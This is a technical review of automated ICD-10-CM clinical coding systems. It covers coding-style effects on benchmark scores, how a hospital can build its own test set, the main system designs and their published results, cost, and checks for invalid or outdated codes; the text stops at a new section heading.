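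Shing and colleagues then examined how much of the disagreement was due to error. Two clinical coders reviewed every code from both teams side by side, marked each as defensible or not, and wrote a reason for each rejection. They accepted 202 of the 225 Yuan codes (89.8%) and 197 of the 228 MedCodER codes (86.4%). Removing the rejected codes raised the overlap only from 73% to 77%.

Shing and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap is coding style, meaning a coder's or site's habits about what to code and how much documentation to require. In their example, two teams coded the same patient with constipation. One chose K59.09, other constipation, and Z28.310. The other chose K59.00, unspecified constipation, and G82.50, unspecified quadriplegia. The lists share no codes, yet an auditor found all four codes defensible.

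The example also shows a weakness in the audit, which is that the auditors judged only the codes on the lists and did not look for missing ones. Quadriplegia could easily affect the treatment of constipation, and the outpatient rules would then require its code. In that case the team that left out G82.50 made an error, but the audit would still record the difference as style. Some of the remaining gap of 23 percentage points is therefore probably due to wrongly omitted codes. The paper also does not report how often the two auditors agreed.

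Coders clearly have habits, such as skipping symptom codes, as coders did in MDACE. Shing and colleagues also cite an economic study in which patients in private Medicare plans, whose payments depend on recorded diagnoses, had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than under traditional Medicare. It is harder to tell how much of a system's low F1 comes from such habits.

### A rubric for coding style

Shing and colleagues write the task as p(code | note, ψ), the probability of a code given the note and a style ψ. The guidelines determine which codes are allowed, and the style determines which of those a coder picks. They measure style with a ten-part rubric, with each part scored from 1 to 5. Six of the parts concern diagnosis codes. The table gives the average scores for four of the study's five datasets. "Clinic records" are Amazon's internal collection of real outpatient notes from several hospitals.

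| Habit | Score of 1 | Score of 5 | ACI-Bench, Yuan | ACI-Bench, MedCodER | Clinic records | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem scope | Chief complaint only | Every documented problem | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Inference | Only conditions named in the note | Infers from tests, drugs and context | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Administrative codes | No Z codes | All applicable Z codes | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
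| Specificity | Always unspecified | Most specific code that can be inferred | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Active management | Only if treatment changed | Any documented condition | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Comorbidities | Only the focal problem | All that the note mentions | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The other four parts cover CPT codes, the American Medical Association's codes for procedures and visits. They concern how much evidence a coder requires to code a procedure, what level of visit the coder bills, how freely the coder adds modifiers, and how many diagnoses the coder attaches to each procedure.

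A language model read each sample note with its reference codes and scored the encounter on the rubric, skipping any part of the rubric that did not apply. The researchers averaged the scores for each dataset and turned the averages into written instructions. For example, a problem scope of 3 became an instruction to code the chief complaint and all problems "actively addressed today". The researchers put these instructions before the note and asked Claude Opus 4.8 for codes, without training the model further.

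The fifth dataset, also internal to Amazon, consists of summaries of outpatient conversations. The table below gives the average F1 per encounter on all five datasets. The improved prompt is the researchers' best attempt at a prompt that does not describe the dataset's style.

| Prompt | Conversation summaries | Clinic records | ACI-Bench, Yuan | ACI-Bench, MedCodER | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
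| Simple | 0.445 | 0.288 | 0.477 | 0.458 | 0.488 |
| Simple, matching style | 0.591 | 0.552 | 0.696 | 0.659 | 0.461 |
| Improved | 0.570 | 0.385 | 0.609 | 0.601 | 0.455 |
| Improved, matching style | 0.598 | 0.561 | 0.657 | 0.641 | 0.465 |
| Simple, every part set to 1 | 0.352 | 0.511 | 0.507 | 0.544 | 0.107 |
| Simple, every part set to 5 | 0.310 | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.253 | 0.384 |

With the simple prompt, a matching style raised F1 on every outpatient dataset, by as much as 0.26 on the clinic records. Setting every part of the style to 5 lowered F1 on all of them, so the model was clearly following the instructions. Two published methods, including the generate-and-verify pipeline of Yuan and colleagues, also improved on outpatient notes with the style instructions. For CPT codes, the matching style raised F1 by 0.05 on the conversation summaries but did not raise it on the clinic records.

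### How much of the error is style

Shing and colleagues conclude that much of the measured model error is really a difference in style. The improved prompt is a check on this claim because it doesn't describe the team's style. On the Yuan codes, it raised F1 from 0.477 to 0.609, while the simple prompt with style instructions reached 0.696. Better prompting alone thus achieved about 60% of the gain from adding style instructions to the simple prompt. Adding them to the improved prompt raised F1 to 0.657, a further gain of only 0.048.

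General advice about outpatient coding can also bring a model closer to a team's habits, so its effect may overlap with that of style instructions. Shing and colleagues describe style instructions as a controlled form of prompt optimisation. It is therefore uncertain how much style instructions contribute on this dataset, but the gain is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.22 F1. The pattern is similar on the MedCodER codes and the conversation summaries, where adding style instructions to the improved prompt raised F1 by 0.04 and 0.03.

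The clinic records are the exception. The improved prompt reached only 0.385 on them, and style instructions added another 0.18. The average scores show that these coders recorded little beyond the chief complaint and almost no comorbidities, so the model had to return fewer codes to match them. Even the crude instruction to set every part to 1 raised the simple prompt's result from 0.288 to 0.511.

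A hospital probably should not want a system to copy this habit. The reference codes for the clinic records came from mixed sources, possibly with help from AI, and a list of only the chief complaint can break the outpatient rule on conditions that affect care. A system that copied the habit would get a higher F1 score but might follow the coding guidelines less closely. Shing and colleagues note that some of the preferences in their rubric approach the limits of compliance, and that they do not endorse a preference by measuring it.

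The rubric also does not explain the disagreement that prompted the study. The paper reports that the average profiles of the two ACI-Bench teams agree on five of the six diagnosis parts, although the teams differ on about a quarter of their codes. When both teams were compared on the same notes, the model given the style instructions had an F1 of 0.675 against either team. The instructions appear to teach the model how outpatient coders generally work, which is useful, but not how the two teams differ.

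The researchers also tried a separate profile for each encounter, which reached 0.707 on the Yuan codes. That figure is only an upper bound, because each profile came from the encounter's own reference codes and therefore contained part of the answer.

On MIMIC-IV, F1 fell slightly with style matching, from 0.488 to 0.461. Shing and colleagues suspect that the rubric does not fit inpatient coding. They designed it on outpatient notes with 2.3 codes per encounter, while MIMIC-IV stays average 14.5, so the MIMIC-IV coders score near the top of the scale on several parts. The missing documents are another likely cause, because a description of the coder's habits cannot help the model find evidence in a note it never received.

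A vendor who blames a low score on local coding style should have to show that style is the cause. The vendor can test this by running the same system with and without a written description of the site's coding habits, starting from a prompt that is already good.

### Building a local test set

No public dataset combines a hospital's own notes, the current coding rules and its mix of patients, so a hospital that plans to use a system needs its own test. The following steps keep the useful features of the datasets above and avoid their known faults.

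1. Draw encounters at random from recent records, separately for each setting and specialty where the system will work. Include every document that the hospital's coders may use, and give the system the same documents. Set these encounters aside before anyone adjusts a prompt or trains a model.

2. Choose a size that can answer the question. With two codes per visit, 120 outpatient notes give about 240 reference codes. If the system finds 70% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 64% to 76%, and it is wider in practice because errors cluster within notes. That is enough to reject a bad system but not to rank two similar ones. Rare codes and injuries need extra encounters of their own.

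3. Write down the edition of the rules and any local conventions, such as which status codes the site reports. Keep the two apart. If the instructions change an official rule, as the MDACE instruction on symptoms did, the test will penalise a system for following the guidelines.

4. Have two qualified coders code every encounter independently. They should not see each other's work, the codes already billed or the output of any system. Ask them to mark the evidence for each code and to put the codes in order.

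5. Measure agreement before the coders talk, on all the encounters and not just a pilot. Compare the codes themselves and ignore where each coder found the evidence. Then score one coder against the other as if the second coder were a system. This gives the human figure against which to judge the software.

6. Give the disagreements to a third, senior coder, who decides whether a code is wrong, whether one coder missed a required code, or whether the guidelines allow either choice. The third coder should also look for codes that both coders missed. Where the note is too unclear to code without a query to the provider, record that as the right answer.

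7. Mark each code in the final key as required, optional or one of a group of alternatives. Accept an alternative only if it complies with the guidelines. A diagnosis that an outpatient note calls "probable" is wrong even if everyone at the site codes it.

8. When the rules change, have the same coders recode a sample under both the old and the new edition. The difference will then reflect the rules more than the people.

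Systems will sometimes return a defensible code that none of the coders considered. The senior coder can review such codes, but should not know whether a system or a person proposed them. Otherwise the senior coder could easily become more lenient towards a product the hospital already wants to buy. The evaluator should report the score before and after this review.

Scoring against such a key needs only small changes to the usual counts. A required code that the system leaves out is a false negative. An optional code counts neither for nor against the system. If the system assigns one code from a group of alternatives, that code is a true positive, and a second code from the same group is a false positive.

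In the constipation example, suppose the senior coder decides that quadriplegia affected the patient's care. G82.50 is then required, K59.00 and K59.09 are alternatives, and Z28.310 is optional. Here is how three possible outputs would score:

| System's codes | F1 against first team | F1 against second team | F1 against the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| K59.09, G82.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| K59.09, Z28.310 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
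| K59.00, K59.09, Z28.310 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first output is correct but gets only half marks against either team's list. The second matches the first team's list exactly but loses marks against the key because it misses the quadriplegia. The third also misses the quadriplegia and reports the same constipation twice, but it would score higher than the correct output against the first team's list alone.

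## System designs and their benchmark results

Automated coding systems have four main designs. A supervised classifier scores every code in a fixed list. In direct prompting, a language model writes the codes. In tree search, a model works down from the chapters of the tabular list to the billable codes. Multi-step workflows extract evidence from the note, look up candidate codes and verify them. On MDACE, the highest-scoring workflow has about the same F1 as the usual classifier, with higher recall and lower precision.

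### The supervised classifier

Huang, Tsai and Chen (2022), in *PLM-ICD*, built their classifier on a BERT-style encoder, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers but does not write text. PLM-ICD processes a note in four steps:

1. It cuts the note into segments, because the encoder can read at most 512 tokens at a time.
2. The encoder turns each token t into a vector h(t), a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. PLM-ICD joins the vectors from all segments, so it can use the whole note.
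3. For each code c, it gives every token a weight, using a vector u(c) that it learned for that code. Researchers call this label-wise attention.
4. It turns the weighted sum of the tokens into a score between 0 and 1, and returns the codes that score above a threshold.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps are:

- α(c,t) = exp(u(c) · tanh(W h(t))) / Σₛ exp(u(c) · tanh(W h(s)))
- f(c) = Σₜ α(c,t) h(t)
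- score(c) = σ(w(c) · f(c) + b(c))

All codes share the matrix W, but each code has its own w(c) and b(c). The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the outpatient note from the first section, the weights for M17.12 should fall mostly on "primary osteoarthritis of the left knee".

Much of the design's strength seems to come from label-wise attention. Motzfeldt and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small text-generating model, to write codes for MIMIC-III notes that needed only the 50 most common codes. Its micro F1 was 0.40, compared with 0.71 for PLM-ICD. When they replaced the text-generating part of the model with label-wise attention, its F1 rose to 0.71.

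The classifier learns a code's vectors mainly from notes that carry the code, so it needs many examples of each code. *CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026) reports a micro F1 of 0.567 for PLM-ICD on the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV, but a macro F1 of only 0.049. About three quarters of the codes in that dataset have ten or fewer training examples. PLM-CA, a close relative of PLM-ICD, scored 0.60 on codes with more than 500 examples and 0.02 on codes with ten or fewer.

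CoLa-ICD reduces this weakness by giving the classifier several phrases for each code, drawn from a medical vocabulary and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by linking codes that often occur together. F1 on the rarest codes rose to 0.20 and overall micro F1 to 0.600. CoLa-ICD never sends patient notes to Gemini, which avoids a privacy problem.

A classifier can return only the codes in its list, so it cannot invent a code, but it also cannot return one that took effect after its training data ended. A hospital has to collect coded notes before it can retrain the model. The version of PLM-ICD that Gan and colleagues tested covered about 16,000 codes, roughly a fifth of ICD-10-CM. Classifiers also transfer poorly between settings. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), three older classifiers trained on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries had low F1 on ACI-Bench,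 probably because outpatient notes differ in content from discharge summaries.

Some developers use a classifier to propose codes and a language model to filter them. Akkhawatthanakun, Narupiyakul and colleagues (*Integrating Agentic AI to Automate ICD-10 Medical Coding*, 2025) tested this on 19,801 MIMIC-IV summaries. PLM-ICD proposed 15 codes for each summary, with a precision of 55.8%. Small language models then cut the list to between two and eight codes. Precision was 55.1% with Llama 3.2 3B as the filter.

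Filtering with Llama 3.2 3B shortened the list of codes without making it more reliable, since deleting codes at random would also have left precision near 55.8%. The researchers nevertheless call filtering the best trade-off. The study did not measure recall, so it does not show how many correct codes the filter deleted.

### Direct prompting

The simplest way to use a language model is to give it the note and ask for the codes. The prompt usually names the code set and specifies an output format that a program can read. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) includes prompts that add three similar notes with their codes as examples and others that ask for a short rationale before the codes.

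This design needs no training data and can in principle return any code. But the model has to produce the code from memory, and it is more reliable on the medicine than on the code strings. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps* describes a test of this in which a model could ask unlimited questions of a simulated clinician that had the correct codes and could describe them but not name them. The model's F1 on one set of synthetic notes still reached only 0.44, because it turned correct descriptions into codes that were close but wrong. Boyle, Kascenas and colleagues (2023), in *Automated clinical coding using off-the-shelf large language models*, allowed for this problem by matching a model's answers to ICD in two ways, by the code and by the description.

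Prompting a model to reason before answering or to review its own codes helps little. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on MDACE with all of ICD-10-CM available. F1 was 0.30 with a plain prompt, 0.31 when the model reasoned first, and 0.32 with a vote across several reasoned answers. Gan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review its own codes without reference material, and F1 stayed at 0.41 after one review and after two.

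Adding examples to the prompt helps more. In Gan and colleagues' tests on MDACE's validation notes, F1 was 0.38 with no examples, 0.42 with one similar coded note, 0.44 with two and 0.43 with three. The examples came from MDACE's training notes, so the model may also have learned the MDACE coders' habits from them.

Small models do very badly at this task. In the filtering study, precision for direct prompting ranged from 1.5% to 34.6% across three small open models and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

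### Searching down the code tree

Tree search lets the model choose from a list of real codes, so it does not have to remember them. Boyle and colleagues start at the top of the ICD tree and show the model the titles of the branches below. The model picks the branches that the note supports, and the program repeats this step under each one until every path ends in a billable code. They used Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without any training on coded notes.

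Tree search is difficult because the model must make its broadest choices first, based on the least specific titles. If it skips a chapter, it loses every code in that chapter. Guessing the right chapter is also hard for conditions like sepsis. Gan and colleagues ran tree search on MDACE with a limit of 50 steps, and it had the lowest F1 of the language-model designs for all five models they tried. Its highest F1 was 0.22, with GPT-5.

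Training greatly improves the method. In *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*, Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3 4B, to move down the tree of ICD codes. A program shows the branches at one level, and the model selects some of them. The program rejects any branch it did not show, records billable codes as the model reaches them, and shows the next level. Coding a note takes 12 to 14 turns.

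The researchers made the training examples by tracing each reference code back to its chapter. The model learned to imitate the correct selections at each level. Without this training, it could not follow the procedure and scored about 0.001.

The trained model reached a micro F1 of 0.709 on the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-IV and 0.527 on 15,761 codes. PLM-ICD scored only 0.196 on the larger set in the same study. This gap is not decisive evidence for tree search, because Singh and colleagues write that the classifiers had only 2,000 training notes, so PLM-ICD saw fewer than five examples of most codes. Its F1 of 0.567 in the CoLa-ICD study, which used far more of MIMIC-IV, is a fairer measure of its performance, although the two test sets differ.

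The best tree-search model also had 3,000 more training notes than that. With 2,000 notes, it scored 0.478, about the same as another classifier, LAAT, at 0.483, but it was clearly better on rare codes, with a macro F1 of 0.217 against LAAT's 0.099. Trained tree search therefore looks most useful for a hospital with a few thousand coded notes and many rare diagnoses.

Adding reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for the F1 of its final list, did not improve on the first round of training, whereas adding more training examples did. Splitting the work among three specialised models gave similar scores, and the last model's list of options exceeded its input limit in about 30% of notes.

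### Multi-step workflows

Workflows divide the task into steps, as a human coder does, and give the model the official resources during those steps. A verifier usually makes the final selection by checking each candidate code against the note.

#### Code Like Humans

Motzfeldt and colleagues modelled their system on the four-step NHS routine. Four prompts to the same model, which they call agents, carry out the steps:

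1. The evidence extractor copies out passages of the note that may justify a code. A search program then finds the ten terms in the alphabetical index that are closest in meaning to each passage.
2. The index navigator picks the best of those terms, and the index supplies the codes.
3. The tabular validator narrows down the candidates. It works on one group of related codes at a time, with the guidelines for that chapter.
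4. The code reconciler reads the tentative list with the instructional notes for each code, removes codes that exclude each other and puts the rest in order.

The search program uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This lets a passage match an index term that uses different words.

The Code Like Humans workflow clearly helps the model. A version of Llama 70B trained to reason before answering scored 0.28 on MDACE when Motzfeldt and colleagues gave it only a list of about 1,000 possible codes, and 0.38 inside the workflow with the same list. The best version of the workflow used Qwen3 235B and scored 0.43, against 0.48 for PLM-ICD, but its macro F1 was slightly higher (0.28 against 0.25), which suggests it is better on rare codes.

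The researchers also tested the tabular validator by mixing correct codes with similar wrong ones and varying how much information the model had about each code. F1 was lowest with the bare codes, higher with short descriptions and highest when the chapter guidelines were added. Letting the model reason before answering also helped, especially when there were many wrong codes to reject.

A hospital can update a system with this design by replacing the index, tabular list and guidelines with the new edition. But errors carry forward, so no later step can restore a condition that the evidence extractor overlooks.

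#### RAG-Coding

RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. Gan and colleagues' system starts with codes from the model's memory and then uses the official resources to correct them:

1. The model lists candidate codes and quotes the words in the note that support each one. Its prompt includes the two most similar notes from MDACE's training set, with their codes.
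2. A program looks up the candidates in a knowledge graph, which is a network of codes and notes that the researchers built from the tabular list. It returns each candidate with its parent codes, descriptions and instructional notes, and the model corrects the list.
3. For each remaining code, the model uses the table of contents of the guidelines to find the relevant sections and condenses them into a few rules. For I27.20, unspecified pulmonary hypertension, it finds the general rules on unspecified codes and the rules for circulatory diseases.
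4. The model checks every code against the note and these rules, and keeps, removes or replaces it.

The second step includes the parent codes, so the model receives the excludes1 note at I12 even if the candidate is I12.9. In one test note, the fourth step replaced I10 with I12.9 because the patient also had chronic kidney disease. The outpatient example needs the same correction.

With GPT-4.1, F1 was 0.41 after the first step, 0.47 after the second and 0.51 at the end. Nearly all the gain was in precision. A model that reviewed its own codes without the official resources did not improve, so the resources seem to matter more than rereading the note.

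The examples in the system's first step come from the same hospital's intensive care units and the same MDACE coding project as the test notes. Gan and colleagues, who describe the system as training-free, are therefore not quite right that, unlike PLM-ICD, it does not benefit from similarity between its training data and the test notes. A hospital without its own coded notes to use as examples should expect a lower score.

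#### KREL

Chen and colleagues' system looks up codes before the model proposes any. It consists of a query extractor, a candidate selector and a verifier.

The query extractor, GPT-4o, finds the conditions in a note and rewrites each as a search query in ICD terminology. For example, "CKD stage 3b" becomes "Chronic kidney disease stage 3b". It also records the sentence where it found each condition.

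The candidate selector searches down the code tree, but it uses similarity scores where Boyle and colleagues ask a language model. It starts with the 200 categories closest to the query. At each level it keeps up to 8 codes under each parent and up to 200 in total, so a wrong choice near the top rarely eliminates the right code. The score of a code combines its own similarity to the query, r, with the score of its parent:

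S(code) = 0.5 × S(parent) + 0.5 × r(query, code)

In an invented example, the query about stage 3b has a similarity of 0.80 to N18, 0.84 to N18.3 and 0.96 to N18.32. N18.3 then scores 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.82, and N18.32 scores 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.89. The selector keeps the 30 highest-scoring billable codes for each query, and a second model reranks them by comparing each code's description with the query.

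The selector passes at most 50 codes per note to the verifier, divided about evenly among the queries. This works for a short note, but a hospital stay with 25 conditions leaves only about two candidates for each, which is few when several codes differ by only one character.

The verifier, again GPT-4o, reads the whole note with the candidates, their descriptions and hints about codes that belong together. It rates each code as supported, possible or not supported, and KREL returns the supported and possible ones. The verifier also has to quote the note for every code. For 91% of the codes that KREL got right on MDACE, the quotation contained the words that the human coders marked. Chen and colleagues did not check the quotations for wrong codes, where a reviewer would need them most.

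The steps that use GPT-4o matter most. Removing the verifier lowered precision from 0.48 to 0.11, and replacing the query extractor with a standard medical term finder lowered F1 from 0.51 to 0.24. Replacing the search down the tree with a plain similarity search lowered F1 by only 0.03.

#### Other workflows

In MedCodER, by Baksi and colleagues, a language model extracts the diagnoses and proposes codes from memory. A search program adds the codes whose descriptions best match the diagnoses, and the model then reranks the combined list.

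*MedDCR* automates the design of the coding workflow. A program proposes a sequence of steps, runs it, scores the results and uses the score to propose a better one. It keeps an archive of earlier workflows, which starts with general strategies, such as having a model refine its answer, and coding strategies, such as filtering out weak codes. This could save a hospital a lot of trial and error, but a workflow chosen for its score on one set of notes may fit that set's coding style.

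Yock and colleagues give the model tools and let it decide the order of steps. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 looked up colitis, appendicitis and sleep apnoea in the index, then consulted the inpatient guideline on uncertain diagnoses. It also returned G47.33, obstructive sleep apnoea, which was in the patient's history. The human coders had left it out because nobody had treated the condition during the stay, but the paper considers the model's choice defensible.

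### Benchmark scores

The table gives micro-averaged scores. The rows for MDACE with all notes and for MDACE-2025 come from Gan and colleagues, the row for 1,000 MIMIC-IV notes from Singh and colleagues, and the rest from Chen and colleagues.

| Test notes | System | Model | Codes to choose from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDACE, all notes | PLM-ICD | Own classifier | About 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
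| | Tree search | GPT-5 | About 70,000 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| | MedCodER | GPT-5 | About 70,000 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | Code Like Humans | GPT-5 | About 70,000 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| | RAG-Coding | GPT-5 | About 70,000 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MDACE-2025 | PLM-ICD | Own classifier | About 16,000 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| | RAG-Coding | GPT-5 | About 70,000 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| MDACE, discharge summaries | Direct prompting | GPT-4o | 72,750 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
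| | Code Like Humans | GPT-4o | 72,750 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| | KREL | GPT-4o | 72,750 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| ACI-Bench | PLM-ICD | Own classifier | 132 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| | MedDCR | Not named | 132 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | KREL | GPT-4o | 132 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-IV, 500 notes | Direct prompting | GPT-4o | 72,750 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| | KREL | GPT-4o | 72,750 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
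| MIMIC-IV, 1,000 notes | Trained tree search | Qwen3 4B | 15,761 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The most reliable comparisons are within the MDACE rows from Gan and colleagues, who ran every system on the same notes and the language-model systems on the same models. RAG-Coding had the highest F1 of the language-model systems with each of the five models. Its F1 ranged from 0.41 with Qwen3 235B to 0.54 with GPT-5, so the choice of model affected F1 more than the choice between RAG-Coding and Code Like Humans.

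Its lead over PLM-ICD on MDACE is too small to be strong evidence that it is better. The test has only 61 encounters, and the researchers estimated variation by running each system three times on the same encounters, so their estimate does not show how much the scores would change with other patients. The lead on MDACE-2025 is larger. Gan and colleagues attribute it to PLM-ICD's older training data and its trouble with similar Z codes, though one person's coding decisions may also have contributed.

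Scores from different parts of the table are not strictly comparable, for several reasons.

Chen and colleagues limited the ACI-Bench systems to 132 codes, the same as the number of different codes in the reference lists of the 120 test notes. Every option was therefore correct for at least one note. If no test patient has osteoarthritis of the right knee, for example, a system cannot wrongly return M17.11. KREL's F1 of 0.70 can be fairly compared with the scores of systems under the same restriction, but a clinic that doesn't restrict codes this way should expect a lower score.

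Systems usually score lower when they can choose from more codes, but the size of the drop depends on how researchers restrict the choice. PLM-ICD's F1 on MDACE fell from 0.48 to 0.46 when Motzfeldt and colleagues raised its options from about 1,000 codes to 6,000, and Code Like Humans' F1 fell by 0.06 when its options rose from 1,000 to 70,000. Gan and colleagues instead let RAG-Coding choose from all the codes and then deleted any that PLM-ICD could not have returned. With GPT-5, this raised F1 by only 0.01. Singh and colleagues' score fell from 0.709 on 50 codes to 0.527 on 15,761, but the larger choice of codes is not the only cause, because the 50-code test also removes the rarer reference codes, leaving 5.3 codes per note compared with 13.2 in the full test.

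Chen and colleagues ran KREL themselves but copied all the other ACI-Bench scores from the MedDCR paper. Their table does not name the model behind MedDCR's score, so part of KREL's lead of 0.18 could come from a difference in models or from small differences in the test.

**The same system gets different scores in different papers.** Using GPT-4o and choosing from all ICD-10-CM codes, Code Like Humans has an F1 of 0.36 on MDACE in Gan and colleagues' paper and 0.29 in Chen and colleagues'. Gan and colleagues found lower precision than recall (0.29 and 0.47), while Chen and colleagues found the reverse (0.40 and 0.23).

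Differences in the test notes probably explain part of this. Gan and colleagues ran the system on all 116 notes and merged the codes for each encounter, which tends to raise recall and add wrong codes. Chen and colleagues used only the 61 discharge summaries. For the same reason, it would be risky to conclude that KREL is better than RAG-Coding from their scores with GPT-4o (0.51 and 0.45).

**Researchers tune their own systems more carefully than the ones they compare against.** Gan and colleagues chose the number of examples for RAG-Coding by testing on MDACE's validation notes. For MedCodER and tree search, they used the original papers' recommended settings, which may not be best for MDACE. A buyer should treat any published lead over a rival system as an upper estimate.

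### Models behind the scores

The newest model named in the table is GPT-5, from August 2025, which Gan and colleagues ran with its reasoning set to low. They also ran DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 235B, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *LearnActCoder* (2026), which gives coding agents a memory of past errors, was also tested with GPT-5, on 500 notes each from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

Other studies used somewhat newer models. Yock and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 Turbo, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, and Shing and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 in their study of coding style. No system in the table has a published score with a model from the second half of 2026.

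Newer models would probably score higher, but it is hard to say by how much. RAG-Coding's score rose by 0.08 when Gan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, and by only 0.01 more with GPT-5. A hospital considering a current model would need to run its own test.

### Cost

Gan and colleagues found that RAG-Coding with GPT-4.1 used about 113,000 tokens and cost $0.25 per encounter on MDACE's validation set, where an encounter has about two notes. They did not report the cost with GPT-5, which produced the higher scores in the table.

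Summarising the guidelines accounted for $0.17 of the $0.25 cost per encounter. A hospital can store and reuse the summary for each code, which would lower the cost to about $0.08 in the long run. The system would still need to create a summary the first time a code comes up, and the hospital would have to rebuild the collection when the guidelines change.

For 10,000 encounters, the totals are $2,500 and $800. Both are small next to the cost of coders' time, which averages half an hour per inpatient case, so for assisted coding the time spent reviewing codes matters more than the price of the model.

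The other designs need different resources. PLM-ICD reads each note once with a small model, but the hospital has to pay for training it. Tree search can take dozens of language model calls per note, though Singh and colleagues' trained version uses a model small enough to run on a single graphics card. KREL needs GPT-4o to extract the queries and verify the codes, and runs its search and reranking models on one local graphics card.

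A classifier can also reduce the number of language model calls. In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026), a classifier proposes ten candidate codes for each diagnosis, and the system calls a language model only in selected cases. The study covers only short diagnosis phrases and parent codes, so the method still needs to be tested on whole notes and billable codes.

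## Checking for invalid codes and near misses

Every system design produces some wrong codes. Some would be wrong for any patient, and software can find these by looking up each code in the official list. The rest are real, billable codes that do not fit the patient, and finding them requires checking the note.

| Fault | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The code never existed | Z99.999W | The official code lists |
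| The code is retired | A family of organic-solvent poisoning codes that ended on 1 October 2026 | The list for the date of the encounter |
| The code is not billable | M62.83, muscle spasm, which needs a sixth character | The list for the date of the encounter |
| The code is valid but wrong | M25.561, pain in the right knee, for a patient with pain in the left knee | The patient's note |

In the tests for *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), a model produced Z99.999W, which has the correct format for an ICD-10-CM code but is not a valid one. Checking the format alone is therefore not enough. Some numbering systems end in a check digit that exposes most invented numbers, but ICD-10-CM has none, so the software needs the full list of valid codes.

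### The list has to match the date

The edition in force since 1 October 2026 has 190 new codes, 30 deleted codes and 4 revised ones, according to ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*. There is no grace period. Physicians Practice's *10 FY 2027 ICD-10 changes that will bounce your claims* (2026) explains that the edition depends on the date of service for outpatients and the date of discharge for inpatients. A patient admitted on 28 September and discharged on 2 October therefore needs the new codes. One change replaces the usual code for the most common cause of heel pain with three codes that specify the side, so a system that learned the old code will now get the code for this common complaint wrong.

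A code can also stop being billable while staying in the tabular list. Allzone's *ICD-10-CM Code Updates*, a billing company's page, gives the example of R10.2 (pelvic and perineal pain), which became a parent code in the 2026 edition. N18.3 (chronic kidney disease stage 3) became one in October 2020. Models learn from text that mixes editions and is rarely dated, so they are likely to return codes like these.

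Testers should check the reference codes in the same way. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* gives the model's code M54.50 as an example of a code that is close but wrong, because the reference code was M54.5 (low back pain). But M54.50 is billable under the current edition, and M54.5 stopped being billable in October 2021, when M54.50 and two other codes replaced it.

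MIMIC-IV's records do not show which edition applied to each stay. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) therefore used the official yearly change lists to drop every admission with a code that the 2018 or 2019 update had added, deleted or revised. This left 53,751 admissions that fit the 2019 edition.

### Codes written from memory

Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, tested whether models from 2023 could produce ICD-10-CM codes from their descriptions. They took 15,950 codes that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used in one year, gave each model one description at a time and asked for the code. GPT-4 produced the exact code for 33.9% of them, GPT-3.5 for 18.2%, Gemini Pro for 4.8% and Llama 2 70B for 1.5%.

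The models received no patient notes, so these figures measure memory for codes, not the ability to code an encounter. They also weight rare and common codes equally. In a sample of 200 codes weighted by how often the hospitals used them, GPT-4 got 75.5% right.

Of GPT-4's wrong answers on the full set, 18.5% were codes that do not exist, 12.7% were codes that are not billable, and 68.8% were billable codes for something else. Looking up each code in a list of billable codes would have caught less than a third of the errors, and only about 43% of the codes that passed would have been right.

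Newer models still invent codes when they work from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hospital discharge summaries. The models had to return codes from SNOMED CT, a detailed clinical vocabulary whose codes are long numbers. Between 19% and 55% of the distinct codes they returned did not exist in the US edition, and another 3% to 5% were retired. When repeats were counted, invented codes made up 11% to 19% of the total, because the models repeated them less often, on average, than real ones.

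These rates probably overstate the problem for ICD-10-CM, whose codes are shorter and appear in far more public text. The researchers also work for a company that sells a competing product. This matters for their accuracy scores, because their own software helped produce the reference codes, but it does not affect whether a code exists.

### What search results and tree search fix

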